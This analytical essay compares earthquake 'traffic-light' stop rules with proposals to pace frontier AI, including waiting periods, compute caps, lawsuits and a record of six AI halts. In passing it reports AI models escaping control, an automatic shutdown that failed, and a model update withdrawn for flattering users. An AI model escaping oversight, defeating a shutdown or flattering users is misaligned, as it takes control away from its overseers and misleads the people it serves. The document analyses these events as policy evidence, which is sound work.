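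Suppose the first generation of models takes 180 days to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, the times are 180, 90, 45 days and so on, so any number of generations could fit within 360 days. A 60-day wait between generations would limit them to about six a year, however fast development became. A 90-day wait would allow about four, and a 14-day wait about 26. Even Anthropic's short wait would therefore prevent an unlimited number of generations in a year, but it would hardly restrain a process that produced a new one every month. None of these waits would limit how much each generation improves on the last.

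The White House has taken a gentler approach. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails, and Congress has also stopped short of regulating AI. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to his outside evaluators. Evaluators check each company separately and don't limit the companies' combined activity. But a government that later wanted such a limit would need people who could verify each company's figures, so the accord could still be a useful first step.

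### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own rules to keep out competitors. In September he had told the companies that they were free to slow down by themselves. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals.

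In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic with very different politics, shares part of this suspicion. He wants regulation and agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing it. He doesn't think the AI industry should be trusted to police itself.

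The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. An audit costing 5 million dollars would take 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 50 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns 50 million. Limiting each company's computing based on its past use would also protect today's leaders, as the Edmond order protected the largest injectors. The waiting period should do the opposite, because the company with the strongest model loses the most by not using it, while its rivals have time to catch up. Exempting small developers from audits would solve much of the problem.

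Sacks's alternative also has a weakness, because liability depends on showing who caused the harm, which is often difficult for AI, and on the company being able to pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a November lawsuit, quotes Anthropic's statement in a securities filing that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. A company that would go bankrupt after paying for a tenth of the damage has little financial reason to worry about the rest.

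### Sued for slowing and for not slowing

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. Within a week, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money, which breaks antitrust law. They don't object to each company slowing down independently, but the companies' employees say competition makes that difficult.

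On 12 November four non-profit organisations sued for the opposite reason, asking a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models, Swenson reports. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court prohibit unlawful business practices. They allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including their computer systems. The organisations say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat.

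Like a limit on the total, the claim doesn't require proof of which of the five companies will cause a catastrophe, because the plaintiffs want an order about the future instead of damages for the past. They still have to persuade a judge that the companies' current conduct is unlawful. Much of their evidence consists of alarming statements by the companies' own leaders, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". These statements show what the leaders believed but are poor evidence of the actual probability. The escapes and attacks of 2026 are stronger evidence, though of much smaller harms.

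Other cases concern only one company. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want an order against OpenAI's self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply to Florida that policies should cover the whole industry and "not just one company". The reply is self-interested but reasonable, because OpenAI's customers could move to its competitors.

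A law could remove the conflict between the two kinds of lawsuit. Oil companies in Oklahoma didn't need to agree on how much to inject, because the Commission told them. Amodei similarly asked the government to mediate talks between AI companies, or at least make such talks legally possible.

### What a regulator could count

Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to the barrels that Oklahoma's regulator counted, because both are physical inputs that someone can measure without knowing exactly what they will do. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed in use, and the length of the run. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, about 32,000 chips need 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to treat a model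 as a frontier model. An inspector could calculate an upper limit on the number of operations from the number of chips and the electricity bill, without seeing any code.

But SB 53's figure applies to each model, like a limit on each well. A developer can train three models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and stay below it. A limit on total computing would count the three together, at nearly three times SB 53's figure.

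The link between computing and danger also changes over time, whereas a barrel of water injected next year will raise the pressure about as much as one injected today. If better methods let developers reach the same ability each year with a third of the computing they needed the year before, then after two years a fixed limit would allow systems that would have needed nine times as much computing when it was set. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and would need capability tests to know by how much.

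For some dangers, a total may be the wrong quantity to limit. Two wells that each inject half as much water affect a distant fault about as much as one large well, but two models that are each half as good at designing a weapon don't normally add up to one that can succeed. A regulator would therefore want to limit the most capable model, wherever it is. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accordingly defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of ability. Large groups of agents are a partial exception, since thousands of copies can attempt tasks that a single copy could not.

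Counting users makes more sense for harms that come from everyone relying on the same model, such as an identical mistake in every employer's hiring software. In those cases, a regulator could limit one model's share of the market without restricting the total amount of AI. Companies that host their models can report how many users they have, but nobody can count the users of a model with open weights.

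### Rivals across a border

The Oklahoma Corporation Commission could demand weekly volume reports and survey the pressure in every Arbuckle disposal well within 15 miles of the Edmond earthquakes. It had no authority over Texas, but an earthquake in west Texas doesn't damage buildings in Oklahoma City. The Dutch likewise removed the main cause of Groningen's earthquakes by replacing its gas with imports, whatever the effects where the imported gas was produced. An AI model trained in one country, however, can harm people in another, so moving the training abroad may leave the original country just as exposed and with less control.

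Scher, Abecassis and colleagues therefore propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. Large training runs are the easiest part to verify because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A better training method that a few researchers have developed on a small number of chips is much harder to find, and it might make the agreed limit too high.

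The AI Futures Project sees a case for starting with domestic rules. How much of its lead a country would lose depends on the length of the delay. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, release two generations a year and wait 60 days each time. If the wait adds fully to development time and foreign rivals don't slow down, the Americans lose about four months a year, and their lead disappears in 18 months. With a 14-day wait, it lasts six and a half years. The real loss should be smaller, since companies can do other useful work while they wait and rivals advance partly by copying the leader. A country could therefore begin with a short wait and use the time to negotiate a longer one that its rivals would also observe.

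## How well stop rules have worked

Engineers have used traffic-light protocols since the Berlín project in 2003, and many regulators now require them. A successful protocol would keep every earthquake below the size people had agreed to tolerate and let a sound project continue. Either aim is easy to meet alone. Stopping at the first detectable tremor would prevent almost all damage, but nobody would ever open a reservoir. A limit of magnitude 5 would rarely interrupt the work, but it would allow damaging earthquakes.

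Basel failed on both counts, since its largest earthquake exceeded the red level and the canton cancelled the project. But the damage was mostly cracked plaster. The damage was far worse at Pohang, even though engineers there had a stricter limit and could learn from Basel's example.

### Pohang

South Korea's first EGS project began in December 2010 near Pohang, a port city on the south-east coast. It aimed to produce 1 megawatt of power from a pair of wells (Min et al.). In 2013 Lee ended the case study of Basel by advising the Pohang project to learn from the Swiss failure and develop a more effective safety system. Lee also repeated a recommendation from Basel's risk analysis that a warning system should allow for earthquakes growing after the pumps stop. At the time, Lee was running InnoGeo Technologies, one of the companies in the Pohang project.

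The Pohang protocol had a red light at magnitude 2.0, almost a full unit below Basel's. Between January 2016 and September 2017 the engineers stimulated the two wells five times, alternating between them. On 15 April 2017, a day after the third stimulation ended, an earthquake of Mw 3.2 struck (Korean reports give its magnitude as 3.1). It was well above the red level, but the pumps were already off, so the important decision was whether to restart them.

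The project continued, and Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict 5 People Related to ‘Pohang Earthquake Trigger’* reports why prosecutors think it did. They accused its leaders of setting up the traffic light badly and then not following it, neglecting the seismometers, and injecting more water than the 320 tonnes planned for one stimulation. The lead company had also reported the April earthquake as natural, and officials apparently believed it.

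In August a team of European and Korean researchers tried a gentler way of pumping in the other well and kept the largest tremor to magnitude 1.9. Based on that month alone, the protocol appeared to be working. The engineers then resumed injecting into the well that had produced the April earthquake, and continued until 18 September.

The Mw 5.5 earthquake struck 58 days later, on 15 November 2017. It injured 135 people, drove more than 1,700 from their homes and damaged over 57,000 buildings. Direct damage was about 75 million US dollars, and the Bank of Korea put the total economic cost above 300 million. Prosecutors later blamed the earthquake for one death.

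The government commissioned an inquiry, which reported in March 2019. Its foreign experts included Giardini, the critic of the Basel project, and the seismologist William Ellsworth. The investigators examined the rock stresses, the drilling records, the five stimulations and the tremors (Ellsworth et al., 2019). They concluded that injection into one of the wells had activated an unmapped fault, and that this had set off the November earthquake. When they recalculated the locations of the earlier tremors, they found that those near that well lay along the same fault, so the locations as well as the magnitudes had been a warning.

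A limit on the volume of water would not have helped much either. The engineers injected about 12,800 cubic metres in total, only slightly more than at Basel. In the theory that ties the largest seismic moment to the volume injected, the cap is the volume multiplied by the stiffness of the rock, about 3 × 10¹⁰ pascals:

M₀ = 3 × 10¹⁰ × 12,800 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁴ newton metres

That corresponds to Mw 3.7. The actual earthquake had a moment almost 600 times as large, because most of its energy came from strain already stored along the fault. In an interview with the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, Ellsworth says that volume limits may have some truth to them in some places, but that Pohang shows "it's not the whole story".

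Continuing after April was hard to justify, even though an engineer could honestly have called another large earthquake unlikely. With b equal to 1, the Gutenberg–Richter law gives one earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more for every 200 of magnitude 3.2 or more. One in 200 is a very high chance of damaging 57,000 buildings for the sake of a 1-megawatt plant, and the estimate leaves out the fault that the tremors had begun to outline.

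Giving up in April might not have prevented the earthquake, since the first three stimulations had already disturbed the fault, but it would at least have avoided the last injection. Pohang is therefore poor evidence about what happens when people obey a red light, but much better evidence that a stop rule also needs a rule for restarting.

### Nine years in court

In November 2023 a court in Pohang accepted that the geothermal project had caused the earthquake and held the state liable, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pohang Earthquake Compensation Ruling Totaling 100 Billion Won*. It awarded about 47,000 residents 2 to 3 million won each (roughly 1,400 to 2,100 dollars) for mental distress. Almost everyone else then sued too. Asia Business Daily's *The Largest Class Action in History* counts 499,881 people suing, or 96 per cent of the city's population at the time of the earthquake.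 If each were awarded 3 million won, the state would owe 1.5 trillion won, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *$1 billion in damages* (2025).

If the plant had run continuously for 30 years and sold its electricity at 150 won a kilowatt-hour, it would have earned about 39 billion won, and the residents' claims were 38 times that amount.

The appeal court overturned the award in May 2025. It held that even if the water had set off the earthquake, the residents had not proved that officials or the institutions involved were negligent (Asia Business Daily's *No State Liability for Pohang Earthquake Damages*). In July 2026 a criminal court acquitted the five project figures charged in the case. It accepted the causal link but found no breach of the duty of care, and the prosecutors appealed (이, 2026, *‘포항촉발지진 관계자 5명 무죄' 불복한 검찰*).

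That same month, however, a civil court in Seoul held supervisors liable for part of the damage. An insurers' association had paid about 2.3 billion won for damage to government buildings, including the local prosecutors' office and a prison, and sued to recover the money. According to the newspaper Etoday (August 2026), the court ordered InnoGeo to pay the full sum and made the state's energy research agency and its geoscience institute jointly liable for about 600 million won of it.

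The agency argued that no rule gave it a specific duty to prevent earthquakes. The judges answered that supervising a state project naturally includes protecting the public. Before the first stimulation, the agency had heard at a ministry meeting that earthquakes were possible, and a ministry official had asked for a plan to manage them. So the agency should have checked that the plan existed and was adequate. The judges also faulted it for extending the project after the April earthquake without a proper analysis of the cause.

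Both agencies and the insurers' association have appealed. InnoGeo has practically stopped trading, so it may never pay. According to Etoday, the residents' case was still before the Supreme Court in October 2026. Almost nine years after the earthquake, Korean courts still disagree about whether anyone had a legal duty to check the stop rule.

### St. Gallen, Preston New Road and Vendenheim

Three European projects also had traffic lights and caused earthquakes that people felt.

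| Project | Level requiring a stop | Largest earthquake before the stop | Largest afterwards | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Gallen, Switzerland, 2013 | Set in advance, but a gas emergency kept the pumps running | ML 3.5 | None larger | Resumed, then abandoned in 2014 for lack of hot water |
| Preston New Road, England, second well, 2019 | ML 0.5 | ML 1.6 | ML 2.9, after pumping had resumed | Halted by a national moratorium |
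| Vendenheim, France, 2019–2021 | About ML 2 | ML 3.6 | ML 3.9, more than six months later | Closed by the state in December 2020 |

At St. Gallen, engineers were looking for natural hot water more than four kilometres down. After some small test injections, gas surged into the well, and the engineers pumped in water and heavy drilling mud to hold it back. The ML 3.5 earthquake followed. Turning off the pumps would have risked a blowout in a populated valley, so they were probably right to continue. A stop rule is of little use when stopping is more dangerous than continuing, and the people who write one should work out beforehand when that might happen.

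The English limit was among the strictest anywhere; regulators in parts of Alberta allow fracking to continue up to magnitude 4.0. But Verdon and Bommer point out in *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?* (2020) that reaching the English limit had unusually mild consequences. The operator had to pause for at least 18 hours and could resume once the tremors had dropped below magnitude 0.5. It reached the limit repeatedly. After the ML 1.6 earthquake on 21 August 2019, it waited two days and pumped again. The ML 2.9 earthquake came on 26 August.

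Verdon and Bommer see the same pattern at Pohang. Once water has activated a fault, later injections seem to pick up where the earlier ones left off, even after months. They suggest that letting a lot of water flow back out might reset the fault, but know of no study that has shown this. An operator who waits for the tremors to fade may therefore learn little about whether it is safe to resume injecting.

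*Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK* describes the public opposition that the earthquakes caused as terminal for British fracking. The earthquake that ended fracking there was smaller in magnitude than hundreds that people felt in Oklahoma in 2015. The size of earthquake that people will tolerate depends partly on politics, and residents near Preston New Road stopped tolerating the earthquakes well before the danger to buildings became serious.

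The warning at Vendenheim, just north of Strasbourg, was ambiguous. An earthquake of about magnitude 3 struck roughly five kilometres from the wells in November 2019. The operator denied that its work was responsible, and tests continued. In late October 2020, tremors above magnitude 2 occurred close to the wells, and the operator reduced the flow. It stopped for good only after the ML 3.6 earthquake on 4 December. The ML 3.9 earthquake struck the following June, when operations had already stopped.

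### How far magnitudes jump

These projects are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a traffic light fails. Verdon and Bommer collected 35 cases of earthquakes from fracking: 16 in Canada, 13 in the United States, three in China and three in England. In each case, they looked for the largest jump in size from the biggest earthquake so far to a new, bigger one. A traffic light gives useful warning only if these jumps are small.

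| Largest jump in magnitude | Cases |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 unit | 21 |
| 1 to 2 units | 8 |
| More than 2 units | 4 |
| No earlier tremor recorded | 2 |

In most cases, the magnitudes climbed gradually enough for somebody to react. The largest confirmed jump was 2.7 magnitude units, in the Montney in 2015. If a regulator had set a red light at 2.0 there, the operator could have gone from a green light to a magnitude 4 earthquake in a single step.

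Some of the earthquakes that seemed to come without warning probably followed tremors that went undetected. The first study of an earthquake sequence near Septimus, in British Columbia, found no tremors before the main earthquake, but later studies of the recordings found some. Both cases with no detected earlier tremor come from areas that had only a regional seismic network. The 2026 study of 70,000 fracking earthquakes also found that tiny tremors often, but not always, came first.

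Verdon and Bommer also measured how much the largest magnitude rose after pumping ended. It didn't rise in 26 of the 35 cases. In six cases it rose by up to one unit, and in the other three it rose by more than that, with a maximum of 1.6. The largest earthquake came at most 23 days after pumping ended. The magnitude rose at all three English wells but in only six of the other 32 cases, so the rock may matter a good deal.

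Chance alone would produce some of these rises. Suppose 1,000 tremors occur during injection and 200 afterwards, all following the same Gutenberg–Richter law. Each of the 1,200 is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the largest comes after the stop is 200 in 1,200, or 17 per cent. With b equal to 1, the chance that a later tremor exceeds the largest earlier one by more than one magnitude unit is about 2 per cent. The observed shares were higher, at 26 and 9 per cent respectively. Verdon and Bommer suspect that the difference reflects which cases get published, or that more than a fifth of tremors come after injection stops.

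On this view, a stop reduces the risk of a large earthquake only by preventing the tremors that further pumping would have caused, each of which had a small chance of being large. Stopping halfway through a planned injection roughly halves the expected number of damaging earthquakes, but is far from guaranteeing that none will occur.

Geothermal projects in deep granite may do worse. Verdon and Bommer note that at many geothermal sites the largest earthquake came after the well was closed, which led Baisch and colleagues in 2019 to question how far traffic lights can control the danger. But none of Verdon and Bommer's cases combined a large jump in magnitude during pumping with a large rise afterwards, so they think a red light set 2 to 2.5 magnitude units below the earthquake to be avoided would usually be enough.

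At Basel, that margin would have put the limit at Mw 1.1, two units below the largest earthquake. By the seismogenic-index formula, with the lower index for Basel, the engineers could expect a tremor of that size after injecting about 43 cubic metres of water, less than half of one per cent of what they injected. The rule would probably have prevented the damage, but there would have been no reservoir. The margin of Pohang's limit was smaller in practice than it appeared. A red light at 2.0 plus 2.5 units covers earthquakes up to 4.5, and the one in November was 5.5.

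The calculation shows why nobody has settled on a level that meets both aims, although a margin estimated from fracking wells may not suit granite. In rock like Basel's, there may be no such level, and the traffic light's use would then be to end a bad project early and cheaply.

### Quiet wells and missing records

Verdon and Bommer admit that their sample is biased. Most fracked wells cause no earthquake that anyone notices, and researchers rarely write papers about them. The share of all fracked wells with a large jump must therefore be much lower than 4 in 35. They also had no digital records for 11 of the cases, so they read the magnitudes off published graphs.

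Other gaps in the record may hide bad news. Nakata and colleagues can't show the tremors that the full network at the Patua geothermal field recorded in 2012 and 2013, because a non-disclosure agreement covers them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the data contain anything alarming.

For about seven months, Pohang was an unreported near miss. If the fault had not slipped in November 2017, the April earthquake might still be recorded as natural, and reviewers might now count the project among the protocol's successes. Operators at other sites may also have passed the red level, explained it away and avoided a larger earthquake by luck.

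It is just as hard to tell whether the rules caused the successes. They may have worked near Helsinki and at Haute-Sorne, or the rock might have stayed quiet even if the engineers had carried on. The same problem arises on a larger scale in western Canada. Fracking there has not caused an earthquake above magnitude 5, but Verdon and Bommer think the geology or plain statistics could explain this as well as the traffic lights could.

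In principle, a randomised trial could show whether stopping prevents damaging earthquakes. Suppose that 10 per cent of projects that reach a red light would cause a damaging earthquake if they continued, and that stopping cuts this to 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 projects that stopped and another 430 that continued. No regulator would allow the second group, and there are far fewer deep geothermal projects than the trial would need.

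The evidence that traffic-light rules work is mostly indirect. There is good evidence that tremors usually become rarer once the pumps stop, and that fewer tremors make a large one less likely. But no one knows how many damaging earthquakes the rules have prevented.

### The AI record

The list of AI halts is much shorter, with only six: the five described earlier and OpenAI's pause in staff access to a model for long tasks.

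| Halt | Did a written rule set the trigger? | Could outsiders check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | Yes, by using the model |
| OpenAI's staff access, July 2026 | No | No |
| OpenAI's first training pause, August 2026 | Partly; the company had defined a critical level of hacking ability | No |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | Partly; a rule covered the first 30 minutes, but not the 11-day pause | No |
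| Anthropic's evaluations, October 2026 | No | Only partly; website owners could see what reached them |
| Waymo, November 2026 | No; California made a judgement | Yes, on public roads |

No developer in these cases had published a numerical threshold, reached it and stopped as promised. OpenAI's August pause came closest, because the company had said in advance what it would do if a model reached its critical level. But people at the company had to judge whether the model had reached that level, and they chose the length and scope of the pause themselves.

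Improvising isn't always worse than following a written rule. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users, though nobody had written a rule about flattery. But a decision made under one week's pressures is little evidence of whether the same people would stop again when a rival is ahead or a share sale is due. With a written rule, outsiders can at least see when a company breaks it.

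The September incident is the list's only real trial of an automatic AI shutdown, and the shutdown failed. One failure in one trial is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 2.5 to 100 per cent, so it proves almost nothing about the replacement. It does show that installing such a switch doesn't guarantee that it will work.

AI developers are much better than geothermal engineers at resuming after a stop. OpenAI and Waymo continued, while the projects at Basel, Pohang, Preston New Road and Vendenheim all ended. Because developers lose little by halting, they should be more willing to do it.

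Nobody had stated how much harm was tolerable, so it is impossible to say whether the AI halts kept harm below that level. No serious harm has come to light after any of them. OpenAI had a second escape about a month after it announced its first pause. This resembles the restarts at Preston New Road and Pohang, except that the second escape had smaller known consequences than the first.

Verdon and Bommer could recommend a margin because they had magnitudes from before and after the pumps stopped for 35 sequences. Developers could begin a similar collection by publishing, for each halt, when the first alert came, when the activity ended, what the model did in between and whether the problem returned. The first two facts are already known for OpenAI's September incident. Thirty more records, including embarrassing ones, would let others estimate how much usually happens between an alarm and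 a stop.

Access to the data would still not be enough unless outsiders also judged for themselves what it meant. South Korea's public seismic network recorded the April earthquake at Pohang, and its size was publicly known, but officials accepted the operator's explanation of the cause. For most of the AI halts, the public has only the company's account of how serious the problem was and what caused it.
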